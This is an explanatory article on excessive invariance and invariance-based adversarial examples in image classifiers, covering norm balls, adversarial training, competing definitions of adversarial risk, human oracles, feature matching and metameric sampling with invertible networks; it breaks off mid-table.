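# Excessive invariance in classifiers and invariance-based adversarial examples

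## Two ways a classifier can go wrong when its input is changed

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Since 2013 researchers have known that tiny, deliberate changes to a picture can make an otherwise accurate classifier switch to a wrong label. Classifiers also make the opposite error of keeping the same label when someone changes a picture enough to change its correct label. *Excessive invariance* is a model's tendency to ignore such changes, and an *invariance-based adversarial example* is an input built to exploit it.

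*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that starts with a handwritten 3 from MNIST, a standard collection of grey-scale digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. An automated search changed about 20 of the image's 784 pixels, and people now read it as a 5. A model with standard robustness training still labels it 3.

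In the opposite, more familiar error, the prediction changes although the true label does not. Inputs that cause this error are called *sensitivity-based adversarial examples*. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made a network misclassify images by adding a hardly perceptible perturbation, which they found by maximizing the network's prediction error. The usual illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses, is a photograph of a panda that the network labels correctly and an identical-looking copy that it labels wrongly. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, fooled a large photo classifier by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which is about the smallest change possible.

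Fixing one of these errors does not by itself fix the other. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a classifier that gives every input the same label. No perturbation can change its prediction, so it is perfectly robust in the usual sense, but its output also stays the same when a 3 is changed into any other digit. This kind of classifier has also appeared in practice. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), small networks trained against a strong attack ended up always predicting one fixed class. Such a model is too inaccurate to deploy. The greater concern is models that have high accuracy on ordinary test images but keep their prediction constant over too large a region around each one.

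### From pixels to a label

Most of the classifiers in this literature are neural networks. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner, a grey-scale picture is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per pixel, and a colour picture has three numbers per pixel. The network passes the list through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds learned constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The numbers that come out of the intermediate layers are the *hidden activations*. At the end stands one number per class, the *logits*, and the *softmax* function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$ into probabilities:

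$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's label is the class with the largest probability.

An MNIST classifier maps 784 numbers to one of ten labels, so a huge number of different images must share a label. This is mostly desirable, since a 3 shifted one pixel to the left should still be classified as a 3. It becomes a problem when images with different true labels produce the same output. Two such images may share only the final label, all their logits, or every activation in some hidden layer. If they share every activation in a hidden layer, everything computed from that layer is also the same.

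### Measuring the size of a change

Researchers measure how far apart two pictures are with a *norm*, a rule that turns the list of pixel differences into a single number. Three are in common use. Take a picture of four pixels with values (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0) and change it to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0):

- The L0 norm (strictly a count) is the number of changed pixels, here 2.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, here $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$.
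- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel, here 0.4.

The choice of distance measure can change which of two altered images counts as closer to the original. Switching 20 MNIST pixels from black to white gives an L0 distance of 20, an L2 distance of about 4.5 and an L-infinity distance of 1. Moving all 784 pixels of a purely black-and-white digit 0.3 towards grey gives an L0 distance of 784, an L2 distance of 8.4 and an L-infinity distance of only 0.3. A person may see a new digit after the first change but sees a washed-out copy of the same digit after the second, yet the washed-out copy is almost twice as far away by L2. Carlini and Wagner use all three norms and concede that none perfectly measures how similar two pictures look to people.

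A *norm ball* is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance, called the *radius* and written ε, of a given input. An L-infinity ball of radius 0.3 around an MNIST digit contains every image in which each pixel differs from the original by at most 0.3. An L0 ball of radius 25 contains every image that differs from the original in at most 25 pixels, by any amount.

### Training and scoring inside a ball

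*Adversarial training* is the main method for making a model less sensitive. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

Here $x$ is a training picture, $y$ its label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ the loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. The inner maximum is a search of the ball for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss most. In practice the search starts at a random point in the ball, changes every pixel by a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves the picture back into the ball if it has left, and repeats. The MNIST experiments used 40 steps of 0.01 each. The outer minimum then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the altered picture the label $y$. This label comes from the original picture, and nobody checks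 whether it still fits $x + \delta$.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) still presents the method as a standard way to make a network's predictions consistent across an L-infinity ball.

The usual score for the result is *robust accuracy*. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark and leaderboard, defines it as the share of test pictures for which the classifier predicts the correct class under every allowed perturbation. Computing this exactly is intractable in general, so researchers use upper and lower bounds. Attacks give an upper bound because they can miss perturbations that would change the prediction to a wrong class. *Certified robustness*, a mathematical proof that the prediction is constant throughout the ball, gives a lower bound. If attacks break a model on 40 of 100 test pictures and a proof covers 45 of the others, robust accuracy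 is between 45% and 60%.

Most work on images uses three datasets. The radii below are the usual ones, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The MNIST radius comes from Mądry and colleagues, and the others are the ones the RobustBench leaderboards use.

| Dataset | Contents | Usual L-infinity radius | Usual L2 radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | grey-scale handwritten digits, 10 classes | 0.3 | varies |
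| CIFAR-10 | small colour pictures, 10 classes | 8/255 (about 0.031) | 0.5 |
| ImageNet | large photographs, 1,000 classes | 4/255 (about 0.016) | none on RobustBench's first leaderboards |

At these radii, Mądry and colleagues reached robust accuracy of about 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 in 2017. The best CIFAR-10 model that Croce and colleagues list, from March 2021, reached 66.56%, and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) raised this to 73.71%.

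The MNIST radius is almost ten times the CIFAR-10 radius. This largely explains why the clearest demonstrations of excessive invariance use MNIST, an old and easy dataset. Tramèr and colleagues admit that MNIST can be a poor choice for studying adversarial examples, but say they chose it because it was the only vision task on which anyone had made models robust in balls of non-negligible size. They expect the same problem on harder tasks once models for those tasks become strongly robust.

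### The assumption that the label stays the same

Adversarial training, robust accuracy and certification all use the original label for every point in the ball. This assumes that the ball is *label-preserving*, meaning that no change within the radius alters the true label. Croce and colleagues say that they rely on radii from earlier work, chosen so that the true label should not change, and Tramèr and colleagues state the assumption right below their definition of a sensitivity-based adversarial example.

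The assumption is popular because it lets testers use the labels that came with the test set and run the whole evaluation automatically. Otherwise they would need an *oracle*, a source of true labels for any input, which in practice means a panel of people who look at every altered picture.

The assumption surely holds for a small enough radius, but it has to fail for a large enough one. Mądry and colleagues give a simple argument for an upper limit. An attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which would fool any classifier. They raised this against an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7, which can only mean that the attack was too weak to find the grey square. Their own MNIST model kept quite good accuracy at an L2 radius of 4.5, where the altered digits could confuse a person. They counted this as resistance,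 but it may partly have been the opposite error.

The MNIST 3 that becomes a 5 lies inside an L0 ball of a size that papers typically report, so the problem is not limited to extreme radii. There is also evidence from CIFAR-10. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* showed people the attacked pictures that its best model got wrong, and people misclassified many of them too. The original label was no longer a fair standard for those pictures, although some may have become unreadable rather than acquired a new label.

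Robustness over a whole ball is a defect when the ball contains a picture of another class. A model that predicts 3 throughout a ball containing a 5 must get the 5 wrong, and a certificate for that ball proves that it does. Tramèr and colleagues apply this argument to a model by Zhang and colleagues (2019), which is certified for 87% of MNIST test pictures at an L-infinity radius of 0.4. They accept that the proof is mathematically correct, but it establishes only that the prediction is constant within each ball. Whether that prediction is right depends on what people see in the pictures inside the ball.

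A test for excessive invariance therefore checks the assumption by having people label pictures made inside the ball and comparing the model's output with those labels.

### How the idea developed

The first technique, *feature matching*, came from *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2015). It changes a picture imperceptibly until its activations at a chosen hidden layer closely resemble those of a picture from another class. This is excessive sensitivity relative to the first picture, but it looks like invariance relative to the second, because two pictures that people would never confuse now have nearly the same activations at that layer.

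In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) named the problem and argued that the two errors are complementary. They constructed pictures with visibly different content for which an ImageNet classifier outputs exactly the same probabilities over all 1,000 classes. They did not limit how far a picture could change, so the result did not yet apply to claims of robustness within a norm ball.

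In 2019, Jacobsen and colleagues altered MNIST digits enough to change their true labels while staying within the perturbation limits that robust models were supposed to handle. They found that models with robustness training were more vulnerable to these changes than undefended ones. Tramèr and colleagues extended the work to a certified model in 2020. The two papers have the same five authors and report the same success rates for their main attacks, so they are better treated as one body of evidence than as a finding and its replication. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) combined the searches for invariance and sensitivity in a single method. To probe invariance, it moves an image as far as possible from a reference in the network's representation while holding a chosen unit's activation steady, and it does the reverse to probe sensitivity.

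Researchers were studying similar problems in text over the same period. Jia and Liang published adversarial examples for reading-comprehension systems in 2017. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked people to change a document as little as possible while changing its meaning, and Tramèr and colleagues consider this work closely related to their own problem. Papers on text usually call excessive invariance *undersensitivity*, though some call it over-stability or obstinacy.

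### The order of work for a tester

A tester should first define the error, because the result depends on whose labels count and which input serves as the reference. The tester then looks for changes that the model ignores but people do not. People label the altered inputs, and the model's score is its *agreement with human labels*, the share of those inputs that it labels as people do. These labels also help the tester choose a radius, since they show at what distance the true label begins to change. Retraining comes last, because adversarial training with too large a radius would teach the model the error that the test was meant to find.

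## Defining the error: whose label counts, and relative to which input

At its broadest, an adversarial example is any deliberately constructed input on which the model and the oracle disagree. With $f$ for the classifier, $O$ for the oracle and $x^*$ for the constructed input, the condition is

$$f(x^*) \neq O(x^*)$$

Tramèr and colleagues call this definition difficult to work with because it requires the oracle's label for every candidate input. Researchers usually narrow it by comparing $x^*$ with a starting input $x$. The narrower versions differ in how far $x^*$ may be from $x$ and in whose label must change between the two.

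### The definitions of 2018 and 2020

In 2018, Jacobsen and colleagues compared the two inputs at a chosen depth in the network. Let $G(x)$ stand for the activations of one hidden layer, for the logits or for the final class. An invariance-based adversarial example satisfies

$$G(x^*) = G(x) \quad\text{and}\quad O(x^*) \neq O(x)$$

and a sensitivity-based one satisfies

$$f(x^*) \neq f(x) \quad\text{and}\quad f(x^*) \neq O(x^*)$$

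Because the logits and the class are computed from the hidden activations, a match at a hidden layer is the strictest requirement and a match of the final class the loosest. (The paper's own formula for this nesting has its last inclusion sign the wrong way round.)

These conditions don't specify the size of the change or require the model to label $x$ correctly. Suppose a model mislabels a 3 as a 5, and someone then redraws the 3 as a real 5. The model's label stays the same while the true label changes, so the pair meets the definition of an invariance-based adversarial example even though the model's answer is now correct.

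Tramèr and colleagues removed this case in 2020 by starting only from inputs that the model gets right, so that $f(x) = O(x)$. They also compare only final classes and keep $x^*$ inside a norm ball of radius ε:

| | Sensitivity-based | Invariance-based |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's label | $f(x^*) \neq f(x)$ | $f(x^*) = f(x)$ |
| True label | assumed unchanged | $O(x^*) \neq O(x)$ and $O(x^*) \neq \bot$ |
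| Size of change | $\lVert x^* - x \rVert \le \varepsilon$ | $\lVert x^* - x \rVert \le \varepsilon$ |

The definition excludes inputs that the oracle labels ⊥, meaning "no valid class". Otherwise, smearing a digit until it is unreadable would count as a successful attack on any model without a "none of these" output.

The table only assumes that $O(x^*) = O(x)$, whereas Jacobsen and colleagues' 2019 definition made it an explicit condition for a sensitivity-based example. If the assumption fails, for example because a change inside the ball turns a 3 into a 5, the left column counts the model's correct answer of 5 as an error. If the assumption holds, no invariance-based example can exist within ε, and a tester will find them only at larger distances.

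### One mistake, two starting points

A number line shows how the two errors are related. The inputs are numbers from 0 to 10, and the true label is "low" below 5 and "high" at 5 or above. The model has learned to switch at 7, so it wrongly labels inputs from 5 up to 7 as low.

Now take $x^* = 6$. If the starting point is 8, the move to 6 switches the model's label from high to low while the true label stays high, which is a sensitivity error. If the starting point is 4, the same destination is an invariance error, because the true label has switched from low to high and the model still answers low. Jacobsen and colleagues wrote this down in 2018 for a general input with two reference points:

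$$x^* = x_1 + \Delta x_1, \quad f(x^*) \neq f(x_1), \quad O(x^*) = O(x_1)$$

$$x^* = x_2 + \Delta x_2, \quad f(x^*) = f(x_2), \quad O(x^*) \neq O(x_2)$$

The wrong answer at $x^*$ is the same in both lines. Only the reference has changed.

The choice of reference input still matters to a tester, because some errors are easy to reach from one starting input and impossible to reach from another. Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 on an artificial task whose points lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. A point's true label is the sphere it lies on. Their flawed classifier computes the distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates, and it still classifies nearly 100% of ordinary test points correctly.

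Moving a point along the outer sphere into the ignored coordinates can make the classifier mistake it for an inner point, which is a sensitivity error. Moving a point along the inner sphere can't cause the same kind of error, because ignoring coordinates can only make a point seem closer to the centre. But an inner point can be moved outwards through the ignored coordinates until it lies on the outer sphere, without changing the classifier's answer. If those coordinates start at zero, the required distance is $\sqrt{1.3^2 - 1^2} \approx 0.83$. A tester who ran only sensitivity attacks, mostly on inner points, would have passed this model.

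The change of reference also explains why the unbounded definition becomes trivial when it compares only final classes. An attack then only has to find one of the model's ordinary test errors. On the number line, any high number that the model already classifies as low, such as 6, counts as an attack on the input 4. Tramèr and colleagues give an example with digits, where any unaltered digit that the model misclassifies as an 8 would count as an attack on an image of an 8.

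The test becomes informative again if the tester limits how far the image may move from the original 8. An arbitrary misclassified digit usually lies outside that limit, so the tester has to find an error nearby, and that error bears directly on any claim of robustness within the limit. The tester can instead require a match at the logits or at a hidden layer. An arbitrary misclassified digit may share its final label with the 8, but it is very unlikely to share all ten logits. Such a match, even between distant images, shows that the layer has lost information that people use to tell them apart. The two tests measure different things, and Tramèr and colleagues warn that excessive invariance in the final class implies nothing about a model's feature layers.

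### What counts as robust

*Adversarial risk*, or *robust error*, is the counterpart of robust accuracy and measures the share of inputs for which the ball contains an error. It has no universally agreed definition, according to *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022).

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the common definitions by what they compare the new prediction $f(x')$ with, where $x'$ is any point in the ball around $x$:

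- With $f(x)$, the old prediction. They call this *prediction change*.
- With $O(x)$, the true label of the original input. They call this *corrupted instance*, and it is the error that adversarial training and robust accuracy use.
- With $O(x')$, the true label of the altered input. They call this *error region*, because it asks whether $x'$ falls where the model is wrong.

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, use the names "constant in the ball" for the comparison with $O(x)$ and "exact in the ball" for the comparison with $O(x')$. In symbols their two risks are

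$$R^C_\varepsilon(f) = \Pr_x\big[\exists x' \in B_\varepsilon(x): f(x') \neq O(x)\big]$$

$$R^E_\varepsilon(f) = \Pr_x\big[\exists x' \in B_\varepsilon(x): f(x') \neq O(x')\big]$$

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, give a stricter definition that counts an input only if the true label is the same at $x$ and $x'$ and the model is right at $x$ but wrong at $x'$.

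We can compute all of these on the number line. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the radius is 1. The model that switches at 7 is wrong on inputs from 5 to 7, so its ordinary error is 20%.

The model's prediction can change for inputs within 1 of its boundary at 7, so the prediction-change risk covers inputs from 6 to 8, or 20%. The constant-in-the-ball risk covers inputs from 5 to 8, or 30%, because the model already misclassifies those from 5 to 7, and those from 7 to 8 can be moved below the boundary. The exact-in-the-ball risk covers every input within 1 of the region where the model is wrong, which runs from 5 to 7. It therefore includes inputs from 4 to 8, or 40%.

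The extra 10% are the inputs from 4 to 5, which are the invariance errors. An input of 4.5 can move to 5.5, where the true label is high but the model still outputs low. Under the constant-in-the-ball risk, that output is correct because it matches the label of 4.5.

The table adds a perfect model, which switches at 5, and a constant one, which always answers "low".

| Share of inputs | Switches at 5 | Switches at 7 | Always "low" |
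| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary error | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| Prediction change | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Constant in the ball | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Exact in the ball | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Suggala and colleagues | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Invariance errors (2020 definition) | 0% | 10% | 10% |

The perfect model never gives a wrong answer, yet its robust error is 20% under the most widely used definition. Only the exact-in-the-ball risk includes the invariance errors. In this example, that risk is the sum of the ordinary error, the label-preserving errors that Suggala and colleagues count, and the invariance errors.

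Gourdeau and colleagues give a more extreme case of the first result. Suppose the label of a bit string is whether certain positions contain an odd or even number of ones. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label, so the true rule has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 100% at a radius of one bit. They also point out that either of the two risks can be zero while the other is not.

Diochnos and colleagues show how large the second problem can get. They study rules that answer "yes" when every bit in some list is 1. Suppose the true rule lists 4 bits and the learned rule lists those 4 and 96 others. On a random input the learned rule almost certainly answers "no", and by their formula, changing that answer takes about 50 bit flips on average. The rule therefore looks very robust when robustness is measured by prediction change. But switching on whichever of the 4 relevant bits are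 off takes only 2 flips on average. The correct answer is then "yes", and the learned rule still answers "no", which is excessive invariance. The standard learning algorithm Find-S produces such overlong lists for many true rules.

According to Diochnos and colleagues, the three comparisons agree if the model is right on the original inputs and nearby inputs share a true label. The second condition is the label-preserving assumption, so a test for excessive invariance can't rely on it.

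Both groups prefer the exact-in-the-ball definition, which is the right one for this purpose, but most work in practice has not used it. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes it as much less studied, and *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) defines all three but uses the original label by default. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) calls the error-region definition typically not measurable, because perturbed points come without labels. That is too pessimistic when a tester has a panel of people to label the altered inputs that a search finds. The panel cannot label the whole ball, but every error it confirms raises a lower bound on the true risk.

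More ordinary test data would not help much either. Gourdeau and colleagues consider a label that equals either the first or the second bit of the input, in a dataset where these two bits always agree. No learner can tell from samples which bit determines the label, but flipping either bit makes the two candidate rules disagree. If the true rule is picked at random, any learner therefore has an expected exact-in-the-ball risk of at least 50% at a radius of one bit, even with perfect accuracy on the data. A model that uses the wrong bit keeps the same output when the other bit flips, although the true label changes.

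### Counting only label-preserving attacks

Suggala and colleagues address the claim that robustness and accuracy must conflict. They argue that the conflict comes from the old definition of adversarial risk, which penalizes a model for following a true label that has changed. Their definition removes the conflict in theory. Any classifier that minimizes the ordinary error plus any multiple of the adversarial risk, over all possible classifiers, is Bayes optimal, meaning it picks the more probable label at each input. The old definition gives the same guarantee only if practically no input lies within ε of a point with a different best label. On the number line, the inputs from 4 to 6 violate that condition.

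This settles what counts as a sensitivity error, but the resulting measure doesn't detect excessive invariance, so the constant model in the table scores zero. The adaptive loss in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) has the same limitation. It gives each input its own radius and requires the prediction to stay constant wherever the best possible classifier is constant, but the prediction need not change elsewhere. The "true label" loss in *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) does require the learner to match the new label when the true label changes.

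The most detailed recent analysis of label-preserving attacks comes from Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*. They study two-class problems in which the true label depends on a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights $w_\star$, and the model has learned slightly different weights $\hat w$. An attack is *consistent* if it flips the model's label and leaves the true weighted sum exactly as it was. Such an attack can move only parallel to the true boundary, so it can exploit only $\hat w_\perp$, the part of the learned weights that is perpendicular to the true ones. For L2 distance, a consistent attack on $x$ exists if and only if

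$$\varepsilon \, \lVert \hat w_\perp \rVert_2 \;\ge\; \lvert \langle \hat w, x \rangle \rvert$$

The right-hand side is the size of the model's score for $x$. A model whose weights point in exactly the right direction has $\hat w_\perp = 0$, so no consistent attack on it exists at any radius.

For normally distributed inputs and noise-free labels, the error under consistent attacks of radius ε equals the standard robust error at the smaller radius ρε, where ρ is $\lVert \hat w_\perp \rVert_2 / \lVert \hat w \rVert_2$. If the cosine between the learned and the true weights is 0.9, ρ is about 0.44, so consistent attacks of radius 1 cause the same error as unrestricted attacks of radius 0.44.

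The main result of Vilucchio and colleagues concerns *overparameterization*, giving a model more features than the problem needs. They track the standard robust error, the *consistent robust error* (which counts inputs on which a consistent attack can produce a wrong answer) and the *consistent boundary error* (which counts only those such inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack). Over the range they plot, adding features slightly raises the standard and boundary errors and lowers the consistent robust error. In the limit of extremely many features, the consistent robust error rises instead and the boundary error falls. So whether a larger model is more robust depends on which error one counts and how large the model already is, which they think may explain some contradictory experiments. The derivation covers linear models on Gaussian data, though a small two-layer network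 on the same kind of data showed the same trends.

Keeping the true score fixed is stricter than keeping the true label fixed, so the consistent errors are lower bounds on the errors found when only the label must stay fixed. On the number line, the score is the position, so every move changes it. The model that switches at 7 therefore has zero consistent boundary error, even though label-preserving attacks work on 10% of inputs. These measures also exclude invariance errors.

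### Choosing the oracle

Everything so far treats $O$ as given, but in practice the tester has to choose it. A known generating rule, like the radius of a sphere, labels every point exactly without human labeling, so the tester can compute the exact-in-the-ball risk or at least check that the search finds errors known to exist. Such rules exist only for artificial tasks, so they are useful for validating a test procedure but provide little evidence about how a model handles photographs.

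Having a single expert label the inputs is quick, and may be the only option where lay people can't do the task, as with medical scans. But an expert who also made the image may see what they intended to draw. In the MNIST study by Tramèr and colleagues, one author edited digits in ways that seemed to that author to change the class. The panel confirmed a new label for 88% of the edited digits at an L-infinity radius of 0.4, but for only 26% at 0.3. The person who alters the inputs should therefore not also label them.

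For everyday images and text, the reference labels have to come from a panel of ordinary people. The panel should resemble the people who produced the original labels and receive the same instructions. This matters because, as Suggala and colleagues show, if the reference for robustness is not itself optimal for the task, training that puts heavy weight on robustness pulls the model towards the reference's mistakes. The instructions should also specify viewing time, since a panel that sees an image for a fraction of a second is a different oracle from one that can study it. Diochnos and colleagues mention altered images built to fool people who have little time to decide.

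The panel also needs an agreement threshold. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), which proposes a contest on telling birds from bicycles, accepts an image only if all labellers agree that it obviously shows one or the other. This suits a contest in which any mistake by the model is meant to be indefensible, but unanimity becomes harder to reach as the panel grows. If each of 40 people independently mislabels 1% of clear images, about a third of those images will fail to get a unanimous vote. Tramèr and colleagues instead require 70% agreement on a new label before they call an attack successful. When they pick the images on which to score models, however, they use the most common label, which lets in less certain cases. A tester should use the same rule for both purposes or report the scores under each rule.

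Ambiguous images are the hardest case. Both of these papers let people reject an image as showing no valid class, and neither counts such an image as a changed label. This is the cautious choice, because a model's label can't be called wrong on an image that people can't read. But it can make an attack look more effective than it is. If 100 altered images yield 20 with a clear new label and 50 that nobody can read, reporting only the 20 hides that the method made half the images unreadable. The number of discarded images belongs next to the success rate. If the model can abstain, the tester can also keep the unreadable images as a separate class, with abstention as the right answer.

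## Giving one image another image's internal representation

The strictest version of the 2018 definition requires the two images to have identical activations at a hidden layer. Two ordinary photographs of different classes almost never do, so the tester has to construct the pair, most simply by feature matching.

### How feature matching works

Sabour and colleagues begin with a *source image* $I_s$ and a *guide image* $I_g$. In one of their examples the source is a photograph of a car and the guide a photograph of a dog. They pick a hidden layer $k$, whose activations for an image $I$ are $\phi_k(I)$, and look for an image that stays close to the car in pixels while its activations move as close as possible to the dog's:

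$$I_\alpha = \arg\min_I \; \lVert \phi_k(I) - \phi_k(I_g) \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert I - I_s \rVert_\infty < \delta$$

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the guide through the network once and store its activations at layer $k$.
2. Run the current image, at first the unaltered source, and compute the squared distance between its activations and the stored ones.
3. Work out how each pixel affects that distance, and change the pixels so that it shrinks.
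4. Keep every pixel within δ of its value in the source, and repeat from step 2.

They used l-BFGS-b, a standard optimizer that accepts lower and upper limits for every variable. They set δ to 10 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, or about 0.039 on a 0 to 1 scale, which is 2.5 times the usual ImageNet radius. At this setting they saw negligible distortion and no trace of the guide in the altered image. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the method as a modified form of the original attack by Szegedy and colleagues that targets hidden activations instead of the output.

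The main tests used Caffenet, a common ImageNet classifier of the time, and its FC7 layer, a late layer with 4,096 activations. Although the objective doesn't use labels, across 100 random pairs Caffenet never gave the altered image the source's label and gave it the guide's label in 95% of cases. With other networks of that period, including AlexNet and GoogLeNet, the figure was 97% to 100%.

Sabour and colleagues measured how close the match was by dividing the distance between the altered image and the guide by the distance between the source and the guide, both at the target layer. A ratio of 0 means a perfect match, and 1 means the altered image is no closer to the guide than the source was. The table gives the average ratios for Caffenet.

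| Layer and weights | δ = 5 | δ = 10 | δ = 15 | δ = 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conv2 (early layer), trained | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| FC7 (late layer), trained | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| FC7, random weights | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| FC7, random orthonormal weights | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

At δ = 10 the search removed 88% of the distance at FC7, but only about a third at the early layer. The FC7 match was also close by the standards of ordinary images. In 71% of Caffenet pairs and 87% of GoogLeNet pairs, the altered image and the guide had the same three nearest neighbours in activation space.

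The last two rows show a problem with using feature matching to study what a network has learned. Caffenet with random orthonormal weights, which has learned nothing, can be matched about as well as the trained version. Sabour and colleagues concluded that the network's structure may be a significant factor. A tester should therefore run the same search on an untrained copy of the model, because if matching is equally easy there, the result is little evidence about the effect of training.

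### Sensitivity or invariance?

People still see a car in the altered image, so it is a sensitivity error relative to the original car image and an invariance error relative to the dog image. It counts as an invariance error only under the 2018 definition, because the altered image is far from the dog image in pixel distance.

The network can still tell cars from dogs. The unaltered car's activations are quite different from the dog's, and only a finely tuned pattern of pixel changes makes them similar. This suggests that feature matching works mainly through the network's sensitivity to such changes, and a more recent measurement supports this.

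Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, applied the same idea to ImageBind, an encoder, which turns an image into an *embedding* (a list of numbers for other models to use). Its image part is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them together. It reduces 150,528 pixel values to 1,024 numbers. Salman and colleagues set no explicit limit on how much the pixels could change, yet the altered images still looked the same as their sources.

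They then measured how fast the embedding changes as the image moves in different directions. The matching search had followed the directions to which the encoder is most sensitive, where the embedding changed about 100 times as fast as in random directions and about 10,000 times as fast as in directions where it is locally constant.

The directions that matter for invariance are those along which the embedding is locally constant. With 150,528 inputs and 1,024 outputs, there are at least 149,504 independent directions in which a very small step leaves the embedding unchanged. This count follows from the dimensions alone, so it would hold for a perfect encoder too, and it doesn't show that any of these directions can turn an image of a dog into one of a car.

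A feature-matched pair proves that two images of different classes can share a representation, but learning what a network ignores requires examining the information that its output leaves out.

### Matching all 1,000 logits

Jacobsen and colleagues used a version of feature matching in 2018 that works on the logits and has no pixel limit. Their target was ResNet-152, a standard ImageNet classifier with 152 layers. With $G(x)$ for the logits of the image to imitate and $\tilde{x}$ for the image that the optimizer changes, the loss is

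$$\frac{1}{1000} \sum_{k=1}^{1000} \big( G(x)_k - G(\tilde{x})_k \big)^2$$

Running 3,000 steps of Adam, a common gradient-based optimizer, at a learning rate of 0.01 produced images with visibly different content but approximately the same logits.

The evidence is a set of example images, with no success rate. The attack may also have worked partly through the classifier's sensitivity to small changes, since the optimization started from a real photograph and could adjust the logits by adding faint patterns. Jacobsen and colleagues call the attack equivalent to feature matching.

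### Running a network backwards

The other method is exact and needs no optimizer. It uses a *fully invertible network*, which has as many output dimensions as input dimensions and in which every output corresponds to exactly one input. An ordinary network loses information at many layers, so it can't be run backwards.

Such networks use building blocks that are easy to undo. One common block splits its input into two parts, $a$ and $b$, keeps $a$, and replaces $b$ with $b + g(a)$, where $g$ can be any learned function. Subtracting $g(a)$ recovers $b$.

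Jacobsen and colleagues use $C$ of the outputs, one per class, as the logits $z_s$. The remaining outputs are the *nuisance variables* $z_n$, which the classifier ignores. For a 784-pixel digit this would give 10 logits and 774 nuisance variables. The attack takes the logits of image A and the nuisance variables of image B, and runs the network backwards:

$$F(x) = (z_s, z_n), \qquad x_{\text{met}} = F^{-1}\big(z_s(A),\, z_n(B)\big)$$

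The result has the same logits as A, apart from numerical rounding. It is a *metamer* of A, meaning a different input with the same activations at the chosen layer. The procedure, which Jacobsen and colleagues call *metameric sampling*, takes one backward pass instead of thousands of gradient steps.

Here is a toy version with two variables. Each "image" consists of a texture value $u$ and a shape value $v$, and people go by shape, so positive $v$ means cat and negative $v$ means dog. The network computes

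$$z_s = u + v, \qquad z_n = v$$

and answers "cat" when $z_s$ is positive. To invert it, set $v = z_n$ and $u = z_s - z_n$.

Image A is a cat with $(u, v) = (1, 1)$, so its outputs are $z_s = 2$ and $z_n = 1$. Image B is a dog with $(u, v) = (-1, -1)$, so its outputs are $z_s = -2$ and $z_n = -1$. The network labels both correctly. Combining $z_s = 2$ from the cat with $z_n = -1$ from the dog and inverting gives $u = 3$ and $v = -1$. The resulting image has the shape of a dog and exactly the cat's score.

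The new image also has a texture value of 3, although both originals had values between −1 and 1. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that metamers follow the distribution of real images only if the logits and the nuisance variables are statistically independent. In the toy data the two always have the same sign, so pairing one image's logits with the other's nuisance variables produces a combination that never occurs in the data.

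Inverting the network always returns some input, so only that input's appearance is informative. If the logits held everything about the class and the nuisance variables held only style, the metamer would be another picture of A's class.

### What the invertible networks left out

The invertible network is somewhat less accurate than the best ordinary networks in the comparison, but not by enough to dismiss it. These are its error rates on the ImageNet validation set. Top-1 error is the share of images for which the model's first guess is wrong, and top-5 error is the share for which all of its first five guesses are wrong.

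| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
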